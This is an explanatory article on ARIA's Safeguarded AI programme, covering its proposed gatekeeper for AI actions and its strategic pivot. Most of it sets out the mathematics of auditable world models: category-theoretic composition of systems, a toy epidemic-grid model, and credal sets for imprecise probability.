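# The ARIA Safeguarded AI programme's approach to auditable world models

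## The programme and the problem it set out to solve

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research with potentially large effects. Its teams are building mathematical tools that let people and AI systems describe part of the world, state what must not happen there, and prove that an AI system acting in it stays within those limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59m over four years and set the goal of providing the kind of assurance people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

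In February 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, set out the case for it in its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), beginning with the weakness of testing. As he described it, evaluators give a model a finite set of prompts, sample its answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. This can reveal problems, but a clean result gives little assurance about prompts outside the set. Users can also wrap a deployed model in software that calls it repeatedly, which creates far more operating conditions than any tester has tried. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, depends on their time and ingenuity. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of an unsafe course of events that would hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Tests cannot give such a bound without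 an assumption about how untried cases resemble tried ones, so the programme's approach is to state that assumption mathematically.

### World model, specification, verifier

The programme's general design comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposes that a safety guarantee needs three things: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system and surroundings in which the AI acts, including the possible states and the rules for how they change. The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable and how probable the others may be. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the model. The strongest evidence is a proof certificate,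 which a small trusted program can check. Weaker forms also count, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound which converges as computing power grows. Nobody has to understand how the AI works inside if the verifier can show that its behaviour satisfies the specification.

Engineers need to model the world as well as place requirements on the AI's output, because the same output can have different effects in different conditions. For example, a controller might read the frequency of an electricity grid from a meter and tell a large battery how much power to feed in. Engineers can write some useful rules about readings and commands alone, such as that no command may exceed 50 megawatts, or that a tiny change in the reading may not cause a large jump in the command. But neither rule keeps the grid stable. The same command in answer to the same reading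 may steady the grid when many heavy generators are spinning and overshoot when few are. The effect depends on the generators, the wires and the customers, none of which is an input or output of the controller.

To state the requirement that matters, engineers need a model in which a variable *f* represents the frequency and equations describe how *f* responds to power. They can then require that the probability of *f* leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz within the next hour stay below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a move from input-output relations to input-outcome relations, and it is why the programme has a modelling language at its centre.

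However, the guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how model error weakens it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and a proof shows the AI to be safe over *n* steps, then the AI is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this bound is about 37 per cent, so a model that is nearly always right may still support only a weak guarantee over a long run. The proof cannot supply the value of ε, which has to be established separately. Their definition therefore requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than the real system can do (a sound overapproximation).

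### The model as root of trust

A proof of physical safety needs a specification about the environment, which in turn needs a model of that environment. The model has to serve as the proof's "ground truth", in Dalrymple's phrase, about the bounds of what might occur. This makes the model the root of trust for the whole certification, because every later assurance depends on it and the proof checker cannot test it. Teams of people must therefore audit the model by examining it and judging whether it fits the real system. The programme's central inference is that the modelling language must be readable, so that people can audit the model, and mathematically exact, so that a verifier can prove theorems about it.

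Most of the obvious candidates fail one of these two demands. A verifier cannot compute with English prose, though people can read it easily. A neural network trained to simulate the grid is a precise mathematical function, but engineers cannot tell from its weights what it assumes about generators. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and such a black-box simulator reaches only level 1. Causal models that human domain experts have fully audited are at level 3, whether or not machine learning helped to produce them. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. The founding thesis describes something close to level 3, with AI "copilots" helping to write the models under the supervision of domain experts. Dalrymple asked for a meta-ontology, a framework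 that allows many modelling languages and many lists of the kinds of things that exist, rather than a single list fixed in advance.

The inference shows that an audit is necessary, but not that people can carry one out on a model of a national grid or an epidemic. Critics doubt that anyone can even build a sound model of such systems.

The programme's documents use the word "semantics" throughout, which can obscure part of an auditor's job because the word blurs two questions. The first is which mathematical object an expression denotes. Formal semantics is the rule that settles this, so that *f* denotes a function from times to real numbers, and the specification denotes a claim about the probabilities of such functions. A proof checker needs nothing more. The second question is what the expression stands for in the world, and this relation is best given a separate name, correspondence.

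A reader of the grid model will assume that *f* is the frequency of the grid. But if the modellers fitted their equations to a single meter in the south of England, a fault in Scotland could briefly push the frequency there out of bounds while the southern meter hardly moved. The proof about *f* would still be valid, but the reader's conclusion about the grid would be false. Checking the proof or the model's mathematics would not uncover the mistake, which is in what the reader took *f* to measure.

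The programme's theoretical work mostly addresses the first question. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theory projects. ARIA asked their teams to define syntax and formal semantics for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Exact semantics also helps with correspondence, because an auditor then knows exactly which function is meant and can ask what instrument measures it. But the answer has to come from engineers, data and, once the system is running, a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens.

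### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple's original plan, more ambitious than developing a language, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only when its actions had been shown to meet the specification. Frontier AI models, the most capable general systems of the day, would supply three components: one to build the world model and specifications with human experts, one to search for proofs, and one to turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easy to verify. The programme was to demonstrate the system in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

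The demonstration rested on a theory about international politics. If scientists agreed that AI with quantitative guarantees could make the world safe from rogue systems in under 15 years, and could earn more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, rival developers might rationally agree to take that route. In Dalrymple's simplified game, the players are deadlocked when the route is slow and unprofitable, but a faster and more profitable route produces a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating provided that the others do. Using illustrative rather than measured numbers, he put the current perception at 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would shift it to 13 years and 6 per cent.

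ARIA split the work into "technical areas" and later renumbered them. TA2 meant machine learning until 2025 and has meant applications since 2026, so the areas' names are less ambiguous than their codes.

| Strand | Task | Original code | Code since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define the languages for models, specifications and certificates | TA1.1 | TA1.1 |
| Infrastructure | Build software that stores models and checks proofs | TA1.2 | TA1.2 |
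| Interaction | Build tools with which people write and audit models | TA1.3 | TA1.3 |
| Sociotechnical | Study whose preferences specifications reflect, and who governs their use | TA1.4 | TA1.4 |
| Machine learning | Develop the AI capabilities for the gatekeeper | TA2 | Cancelled |
| Applications | Try the methods in real domains | TA3 | TA2 |

ARIA funded the programme in stages, opening with a £3.5m call for the theory strand. In February 2025 it offered £14.2m for infrastructure and interaction, expecting to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). That April, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine research teams in the applications strand, two of them led from Oxford. One of the Oxford projects was on automated business processes, and the other was on coordinating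 electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The largest award, £18m for machine learning, was to go to one non-profit.

ARIA never made that award, because it stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. The £18m, roughly three-tenths of the programme's budget, went to the tooling strands instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the capabilities that the £18m was meant to buy to arrive "by default", and thought he would more likely than not have selected no winner.

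Dalrymple's reasoning is persuasive for two of the gatekeeper's three components, because general-purpose systems that get better at code and mathematics also get better at writing models and finding proofs. It is less obvious that ordinary commercial progress will produce neural networks that are easy to verify, since customers do not usually ask for that, and he claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would come.

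In early 2026, ARIA made a second change, shifting the applications strand towards cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but let existing teams finish their work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says the agency did this because events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only from systems that people agree to put behind it. If anyone can obtain a dangerous system without the gatekeeper, defenders gain more from hardening the system's potential targets.

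Dalrymple handed over the programme in spring 2026 after almost three years in charge (ARIA, 2026) and stayed on as technical advisor. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped run it as technical specialist since before its launch. By then ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led a programme on formally verified software at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), made the change of aim explicit. Ammann wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead work on societal resilience by making it cheap to build software, hardware and infrastructure that people can rely on. Dalrymple had already listed resilience among the benefits in 2024. The programme dropped its plan to change how rival developers deal with one another but kept the root-of-trust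 inference. Ammann argued that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which people must audit with care.

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all of the tooling money, and the remaining money was for applications. A cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July, with about £20m on offer, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a newsletter article written from ARIA's side. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) listed awards of £2.5m to £3.5m for each "blue team", which builds and verifies software, and £2m to £3m for a "red team" to attack the results. By the autumn ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A rolling call opened on 4 September 2026, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page gave 31 October as the first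 cut-off and 30 November as the decision date.

The move to software makes it easier to ensure that a model matches the real system, because a program's code, unlike a power grid, is already a formal object. But researchers still have to describe the hardware the code runs on and potential attackers, so the programme asks in its rolling call for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

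## The modelling language

The theory strand's task is to define the language in which engineers write their models, whether they want to secure a program or a power grid. Dalrymple (2024) noted in *Programme Discussion Report*, his summary of a two-day meeting of researchers in Birmingham, that every other part of the programme depends on that definition in some way. Languages already existed for "digital twins", which are computer models of particular physical systems such as a factory. He named Modelica, in which engineers write equations for physical components, and DTDL, Microsoft's language for describing devices and the data they produce. In his judgement, neither could express probabilistic models of real systems or track their versions, let alone state proofs about neural controllers.

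### Ontology and meta-ontology

A modelling language can start from an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of things in a domain and their possible relations. An ontology for electricity might contain generators, lines and customers, with relations such as "feeds" and "owns". Some early AI researchers hoped to write such lists for the whole world. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple rejected this approach by quoting *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that search and learning are the two general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. He wrote that the outside world is endlessly complex, so researchers should not put their own ideas of space or objects into AI systems, but should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

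This is why Dalrymple asked for a meta-ontology, which leaves users to supply such lists themselves. He gave two existing examples, the Semantic Web and ordinary differential equations. The Semantic Web is a set of standards for publishing data as statements that link two things by a relation, such as "this hospital is located in this city". The standards fix the form of a statement, and users choose the kinds of things and relations. With ordinary differential equations, users choose some quantities and write down how fast each one changes, given the present values of all of them. The same framework can model the frequency of an electricity grid or the number of people with influenza.

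The Semantic Web has no built-in rule for how a quantity changes over time, and a differential equation cannot record that a hospital is a kind of building. The programme is looking for a language broad enough to express both kinds of description and many more. Ammann explained in 2026 that hard-coding any one existing language would limit the possible applications too early.

Sutton's essay gives a reason not to fix the vocabulary in advance, but no evidence that a framework open to any vocabulary will produce models that people can read. He was writing about what to build into learning systems, and he wanted the search for good approximations to proceed "by our methods, not by us". The programme wants human experts to supervise and audit every model, so it has to keep the simple human ways of thinking about objects that Sutton advised researchers to leave out.

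A meta-ontology also only postpones ontological decisions. Whoever models the grid must still decide whether a household with solar panels is a customer, a generator or both. The framework itself has a few basic notions, which the ARIA-funded paper *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) calls "our ontology for systems theory". They are systems, interfaces, interactions, and maps between each of these. This ontology is far more general than a list of generators and lines, but anyone who uses the framework has to describe the world as systems that meet at interfaces.

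### What the language has to express

ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals contains the fullest list of requirements. ARIA wanted the language to represent many, if not all, of about two dozen kinds of model, most of which belong to five families.

| Family | What a state is | How the state changes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Quantities that vary continuously, or a whole function such as the voltage along a line | At a rate that depends on the present state, sometimes with random disturbances | Electrical transmission |
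| Markov processes | One of a set of possible conditions | At random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state | Breakdown and repair of machines |
| Petri nets | A number of tokens in each of several places | A transition removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others | Epidemics, delays in business processes |
| Probabilistic graphical models | Values for a set of variables | There may be no change over time; a graph records which variables depend directly on which | Diagnosis from symptoms |
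| Hybrid automata | A mode, such as "on" or "off", together with continuous quantities | Continuously within a mode, with jumps between modes | Thermostats, switching equipment |

Researchers in these traditions often do not know one another's abstractions, and ARIA described this fragmentation as part of the problem. It also said it was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probability or causal modelling.

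The most technical requirement concerns the state space, the set of all conditions the system can be in. Many verification tools assume that this set is finite, or that a finite list of numbers describes each state. The programme wants to assume only that the space is σ-compact, meaning it is a countable union of compact spaces. In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 49 to 51 hertz including its ends. Compactness is useful in proofs because finitely many small regions can always cover a compact set, however small the regions are, so a prover can sometimes deal with infinitely many states in finitely many cases. The real line is not compact, but it is the union of the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on, so it is σ-compact, as is every finite-dimensional Euclidean space.

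A transmission line has a voltage at each of infinitely many points, so its state is a function and its state space is infinite-dimensional. The standard space of finite-energy functions is not σ-compact under the ordinary measure of distance, because no countable collection of compact sets covers it. It becomes σ-compact under the "weak topology", a looser notion of closeness in which two functions are close when a finite number of averaged measurements of them nearly agree. Modellers therefore have to decide how to compare states before they can tell whether a space meets the σ-compactness requirement.

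Dalrymple defines dynamics just as broadly, to include any rule that lets someone deduce information about some observable features of a system's course from information about others. This covers deterministic equations, in which the present state fixes later ones, and random processes, in which it fixes only their probabilities. It also covers nondeterministic rules, which give a set of possible next states without probabilities, as when an operator may throw either of two switches and the modeller has no basis for saying which is likelier. Even a constraint such as Kirchhoff's current law qualifies, by which the currents flowing into a junction add up to zero, although none of those currents comes before the others. A single model may need to combine probability with nondeterminism, which requires its own mathematics.

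Neural networks have to be components too, because a specification for an AI controller refers to the controller. They are easy to represent in principle, since a neural network is mathematically a continuous function from inputs to outputs, but their size makes it hard in practice. ARIA asked for a language that could handle a network of 10⁸ parameters without treating it as a black box. Many networks divide their input space into regions and compute a linear formula plus a constant within each one, and a prover can exploit that structure only if the language exposes it. ARIA also wanted the language to cover controllers that switch between several networks, or that use ordinary algorithms such as a search through a tree of possible moves.

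ARIA said it cared more about the length of a description than about how much computation it would need. This is a sensible priority for a language whose models people must audit, since short models are easier to read. It also reflects the scale of the original plan, since the most ambitious goal in the call was a single composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. No team could write that model as one document, so the language has to let many teams write parts and join them.

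### How models compose

The programme's main approach to joining models comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows compose when the first ends where the second begins. *Categorical systems theory* (2021), an introduction from the Topos Institute, explains this rule with functions. The function 1/(1 − *x*²) has no value at *x* = 1, so feeding it the constant 1 means dividing by zero. If every function has a declared domain (the inputs it accepts) and codomain (the set its outputs belong to), anyone can rule out this combination before calculating anything. Data types give programmers similar protection.

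Few systems exist in isolation. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) gives the example of a living cell, which dies without its surroundings. Systems theorists therefore give an "open" system an interface, which describes every way the system and its environment can act on each other. A team can then join its component to another team's while knowing only the other component's interface.

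Different formalisms join models in different ways. Corfield's *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (2025), a set of slides by an ARIA-funded philosopher, models an epidemic as a Petri net with three places, for susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*) people. An infection takes one token from *S* and one from *I* and puts two in *I*. A recovery moves a token from *I* to *R*. Corfield builds this net from an infection net, which contains *S* and *I*, and a recovery net, which contains *I* and *R*, by gluing the two copies of *I* together. The two nets share this place, and neither sends anything to the other.

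State machines join by directed wiring, in which the output of one helps to determine the input of another. Such a machine has a set *X* of states, an output function *X* → *B* that gives information about the state, and an update function *X* × *A* → *X* that takes the present state and an input to the next state. In Corfield's example, the state is a single bit that flips whenever the machine receives a 1, so it records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. He wires two identical copies into a machine that counts modulo 4. One such wiring sends the outside input to the first copy, and sends a 1 to the second only when the outside input is 1 and the first copy's bit is already 1.

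*Double Categories of Dynamical Systems* (Myers, 2020) describes a "doctrine" of dynamical systems as a consistent set of answers to questions such as whether change is random or deterministic, and whether it happens in steps or continuously. Libkind and Myers use the word for something closer to a recipe for building a whole theory of systems from a small amount of mathematical data. Their recipe for state machines replaces the update function with *X* × *A* → *F*(*X*), where *F* can vary. The machines are deterministic if *F*(*X*) is *X* itself, random if it is the set of probability distributions over *X*, and nondeterministic if it is the collection of sets of states. A theorem about the recipe holds for every *F* that meets its technical conditions, so mathematicians don't have to prove it again for each formalism.

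Engineers also need to compare systems, which they do with maps. Take a system with states *X* whose update function *u* needs no input, and another with states *Y* and update function *v*. A map between them is a function φ from *X* to *Y* such that φ(*u*(*x*)) = *v*(φ(*x*)) for every state *x*. This means that taking a step and then applying φ gives the same result as applying φ and then taking a step. Suppose the first system is a clock with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose update adds one. A map from the clock to a second system assigns a state to each tick, and *v* takes each state to the next, so the map is a trajectory of the second system. A map from a system with one unchanging state picks out a steady state. A map from a detailed model of the grid to one with fewer variables is a simplification. ARIA also asked for relationships in which two models agree only to within a stated distance,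 or in which one model's possible behaviours include all of the other's.

There are now two kinds of arrow, interactions that join systems and maps that compare them. An ordinary category has only one kind, but a double category has both, together with squares that specify when the two are compatible. Corfield illustrates this with sets, where functions are the arrows in one direction and relations are the arrows in the other. Suppose *R* relates people to the towns they have visited and *S* relates households to regions, while the function *f* sends each person to a household and *g* sends each town to its region. There is a square with these four arrows as its sides if, whenever *R* holds between a person *x* and a town *y*, *S* holds between *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*).

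In the double category of systems, a square guarantees that composing simplified components gives a simplification of the whole system. For example, if each regional component of a detailed grid model maps to a component of a simple model, and the maps agree at the interfaces, then the assembled detailed model maps to the assembled simple one. Libkind and Myers point out that earlier categorical theories either described composition but had no maps between systems, or allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces, a restriction that excludes trajectories.

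However, the behaviour of the parts does not always determine the behaviour of the whole. Libkind and Myers acknowledge this, and Corfield gives the example of reachability, or which states a system can reach. Suppose travellers can catch an infection in one region, carry it to a second and bring it back. The joined model can then reach states that neither regional model could reach alone. Corfield hopes the mathematics will measure how far composition fails in such cases. That would be valuable because most safety requirements concern states that a system must never reach.

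### An epidemic joined to a power grid

Dalrymple's example of models that must work together is a lockdown that changes electricity demand. He did not work through it, but a toy version with invented numbers is enough to show where errors can enter.

Start with Corfield's Petri net and convert it to differential equations, using the common assumption that infections occur at a rate proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infected people:

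d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β and γ set the speed of infection and recovery, and *t* is in days. When the nets are converted separately, the infection net contributes β*SI* to the rate of change of *I*, and the recovery net contributes −γ*I*. Adding these contributions at the shared place gives the same equation as gluing the nets first and converting afterwards. Category theorists call a conversion with this property a functor, and write the condition as *F*(*g*∘*f*) = *F*(*g*)∘*F*(*f*), where ∘ means "joined to". This property lets teams convert their parts separately.

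Next, add a policy with two modes. The variable *L* equals 0 in normal times and 1 during a lockdown, which lowers β. The government imposes a lockdown when *I* rises above 100,000 and lifts it when *I* falls below 20,000. This turns the epidemic model into a hybrid system, and *L* is its output. The grid model is a single equation for the frequency *f*, with *t* in seconds:

d*f*/d*t* = *k*(*G* − *D*)

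The model's input is demand, *D*, and its output is frequency, *f*. Demand and generation, *G*, both start at 30,000 megawatts. Frequency starts at 50 hertz, and *k* is 0.000125 hertz per second per megawatt.

A modeller who tries to plug *L* into *D* will get an error, because *L* is either 0 or 1 and *D* is a number of megawatts. To connect them, the modeller has to insert a small component that converts one into the other, such as *D* = 30,000 × (1 − 0.15*L*). This formula contains a claim about the world, that a lockdown cuts demand by 15 per cent. The type system's most useful effect at the join is that the modeller has to write this claim down where an auditor can find it. The finished model uses all three kinds of composition that ARIA asked for: the two small nets share a boundary, the policy switches between modes, and an output of the epidemic determines an input of the grid.

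Types can catch other mistakes. If they include units, the checker will reject a demand in kilowatts and require a conversion between days and seconds. If the formula for demand also needs the outdoor temperature and nobody supplies it, temperature remains an unfilled input on the interface of the combined model. All of this depends on how much the modellers declare. If both models describe their variables only as real numbers, the checker will allow *L* to be connected to *D*, and a lockdown will set national demand to one megawatt without raising an error.

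In the correctly typed model, demand drops by 4,500 megawatts the moment the lockdown starts, while generation stays the same. The frequency rises at about 0.56 hertz per second and passes 50.5 hertz, the top of the safe band, in less than a second. The units and types are correct, but the prediction is absurd, because people change their routines over hours or days and grid operators adjust generation as they do. The modeller should have made the drop in demand gradual. An engineer would notice this error as soon as the model ran.

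Errors of correspondence can be harder to see. In the epidemic model, *L* = 1 means that a government order is in force. The researchers who estimated the 15 per cent may have compared days when most people stayed at home with days when they did not, and people may begin to stay at home before any order. The checker accepts the connection because both variables take the values 0 and 1. If the baseline of 30,000 megawatts came from a year that already included a lockdown, the model counts part of the effect twice, and the checker cannot detect this either. Modellers could declare separate types for "order in force" and "people at home", and the checker would then require an explicit conversion. Someone would still have to label the data correctly, because the checker cannot test whether a label matches the data.

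Topos Institute's principle that systems should interact only through their interfaces makes a large model manageable, but those interfaces can omit real effects. For instance, an epidemic can affect the grid by making control-room staff ill. A model that leaves this out is still well typed, so composition doesn't test whether a model covers every effect that matters to the specification.

### What the theory teams have produced

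ARIA asked each team to solve a problem that a complete solution might plausibly need. It did not expect any team to meet all the requirements, but expected the pieces to come together later. A second phase, with an estimated budget of £1.9m, was to run from September 2025 to September 2026. In that phase, a single lead author would deliver a dissertation-length definition of the languages as a reference for the rest of the programme.

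The teams began from quite different foundations, according to ARIA's descriptions of their projects. Ohad Kammar's group in Edinburgh planned to use quasi-Borel spaces, a setting for probability in which functions can themselves be random, as a "semantic universe" in which to embed the other formalisms. The group allowed that quasi-Borel spaces might instead be embedded in one of the others. In Tallinn, Amar Hadzihasanovic's group proposed Petri nets whose places and transitions change with the system's mode. Radu Calinescu's group in York wanted a universal framework for random processes with some nondeterminism, and Myers's group at Topos Research UK offered double categories. These were plans, and ARIA expected them to change. Alex Kavvos's project in Bristol began as work on a branch of modal logic, and ARIA's June 2026 project list gives it a new title, *Event Structures as World Models*.

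Myers's approach shows the clearest signs of becoming the common one. At the Birmingham meeting in March 2024, Dalrymple already saw an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should each form a double category, and Corfield's slides presented the theory of Libkind and Myers as central to the work. Their paper works out a substantial part of what ARIA asked for in full mathematical detail, with recipes for three broad families of model. The first includes differential equations and state machines, which join by wiring. The second includes Petri nets and similar diagrams, which join by gluing. The third includes some formulations of mechanics, in which systems join by sharing variables.

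*Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, a February 2025 paper that cites the ARIA thesis, modifies Myers's definitions so that maps between states need not be a special case of maps between interfaces. This is useful when a behaviour may assign several possible states to one moment while the interface stays an ordinary set of signals. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and Myers on building stability arguments for a whole system out of its parts. CatColab, Topos Institute's web tool for writing models, applies these ideas in software by representing its modelling languages as small double categories.

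The published framework has gaps where the programme needs it most. The founding thesis included among its early problems a doctrine for general stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous change, random disturbance and sudden jumps. The toy epidemic and grid would be such a system if infections were random. Libkind and Myers do not list this doctrine among their contributions. They also leave to later papers the treatment of time-varying behaviour and reasoning in which each component's guarantee depends on its neighbours meeting theirs.

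The dissertation-length definition did not yet exist in mid-2026, by ARIA's own account. In May, Ammann said the programme aimed to deliver a reference definition and a library of results about composition. In June, three months before the planned end of the phase that was supposed to produce it, the definition was still on the project list as "the intended output". The teams building the software have therefore had to start without the finished reference that ARIA intended for them. They can work from papers and conversations with the theorists, but they risk settling, in code, questions the theorists have not answered.

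### The comparison with Codd

ARIA has repeatedly compared its hopes for the language with the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, published in 1970. Codd proposed that a database should present all its data as relations, which are in effect tables, however the data is stored on disk. A few operations, such as selecting some rows or joining two tables on a shared column, are enough to answer a wide range of questions. Each operation takes tables and returns a table, so users can chain them. SQL, the query language that grew from this work, became the standard way to use databases. In the theory call, ARIA hoped that the programme's language might do for uncertain knowledge in an age of AI what Codd's model did for deterministic data. In 2026 Ammann still used the comparison to describe the most ambitious form of the goal, and added that the heaviest users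 would now be AI agents.

The two projects have a good deal in common. Both separate the meaning of a description from how a computer stores it, and both build large things from small ones using exactly defined operations. They also share a weakness, which is that neither detects when the same label refers to different things. A database will join two companies' tables on customer number even if customer 1047 is a different person in each, and a type checker will accept two variables called "lockdown" that measure different things. Relational databases have been used successfully for half a century, but they still have this problem, and organisations still pay people to reconcile their data.

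The programme's task is harder than Codd's. Codd needed only one kind of object, the relation, whereas Libkind and Myers need several doctrines because Petri nets and differential equations join in different ways. Codd's operations on finite tables always finish, and engineers learned to make them fast. But no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it will reach a given state, so if a language can express such systems, no tool can answer every question its users will want to ask. ARIA prefers short descriptions to efficient computation, which leaves much of that difficulty to the people who build provers.

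Codd published his relational model about nine years before the first commercial SQL databases appeared. ARIA is funding the theory, the software and the applications within a single programme of less than four years, so its engineers cannot wait for a settled definition as the designers of SQL could.

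## How the models represent uncertainty

A model of a power grid or an epidemic has to record what its builders do not know, as well as established facts like those in Codd's tables. Sometimes the builders know the odds but not the outcome, as with a fair coin, and sometimes they do not know the odds either. Dalrymple wanted a single framework to cover both cases, and Ammann kept this requirement in the 2026 thesis.

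### Why one distribution is not enough

A modeller expresses Bayesian uncertainty with a single probability distribution. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the modeller has no basis for choosing one distribution and instead gives a set of possibilities or a set of distributions.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) explains the difference with an urn example made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single probability distribution can justify this preference, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

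Treating every possibility as equally likely does not always avoid the problem. Dalrymple pointed out that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even with a standard measure of size that would give "equally" a meaning. He called it "a common mistake" to assume one implicitly. Suppose engineers know only that a machine's failure rate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. If they spread their belief evenly over the rates, the average rate is about 0.05. If they spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, the average is about 0.014. Their evidence favours neither choice, yet the two averages differ by a factor of about three and a half.

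A purely nondeterministic model lists what may happen but not how likely it is. If a pump may fail and an alarm may miss the failure, such a model can show only that harm is possible. The programme needs ranges of probability, such as "between 0 and 0.3 per cent". In his report on the Birmingham meeting, Dalrymple described "imprecise reachability probabilities", or ranges for the probability that a system reaches a given state, as the most critical feature to model.

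### Sets of distributions

A credal set provides such ranges. It is a set *C* of probability distributions over the same outcomes, each of which is a candidate for the true distribution, with no ranking among them. The set is convex, which means that if *P* and *Q* are in it, so is every mixture *rP* + (1 − *r*)*Q* with *r* between 0 and 1. It also includes its own boundary, so the following minimum and maximum exist for any event *E*:

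lower probability of *E* = the minimum of *P*(*E*) over all *P* in *C*

upper probability of *E* = the maximum of *P*(*E*) over all *P* in *C*

Mixtures never change these bounds, because the probability of *E* under a mixture lies between its probabilities under *P* and *Q*. It is therefore enough to check the corners of the set. The set for Ellsberg's urn has two corners, one with no green balls and one with no blue balls.

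Suppose a pump fails in a given year with probability *p*, between 0.01 and 0.03, and an alarm catches the failure with probability *a*, between 0.9 and 1. Harm occurs if the pump fails and the alarm misses it, so its probability is *p*(1 − *a*). This expression is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed, so its minimum and maximum can be found by checking the four combinations of interval endpoints.

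| Pump fails (*p*) | Alarm catches it (*a*) | No failure | Failure caught | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

The lower probability of harm is 0 and the upper probability is 0.003. An engineer who used the interval midpoints, 0.02 and 0.95, would get 0.001. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over each interval and treated the two quantities as independent would also get 0.001.

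If the specification requires a probability of harm below 0.002, the plant passes under the midpoint calculation but fails under the credal set. The midpoint figure does not guarantee that this plant meets the specification, because the true probability could be three times as high without contradicting the engineers' assumptions. It may well be the better forecast, though, especially for an insurer averaging over many unrelated plants.

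### The price of a safe bound

A credal set *C* is a sound overapproximation of the real system if it contains the true distribution. The true probability of harm then cannot exceed the upper probability. Enlarging *C* never lowers the upper probability, so engineers may replace a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it without invalidating the guarantee. ARIA's ultimate goal for the theory strand is to use its semantics to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains.

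A prover can check that one set contains another, because that is a mathematical claim, but it cannot check that *C* contains the true distribution, which is a claim about the world. For example, engineers who had watched 99 similar pumps for a year without seeing a failure could put the failure rate below 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be just under 5 per cent. They could then prove the bound of 0.003 rigorously, but the proof would assume the 0.03 figure and would not address the remaining doubt about it.

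Widening the intervals is the safest response to doubt, but it quickly makes the bounds uninformative. If the pump's failure rate is completely unknown, *p* can be as high as 1 and the bound on harm rises from 0.003 to 0.1, which is useless to an operator who needs a bound of 0.002. If the alarm's reliability is also unknown, the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because it holds for any plant.

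Moderate uncertainty also accumulates over successive steps. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, where each attempted move has a success probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that it arrives after two moves is between 0.36 and 0.81.

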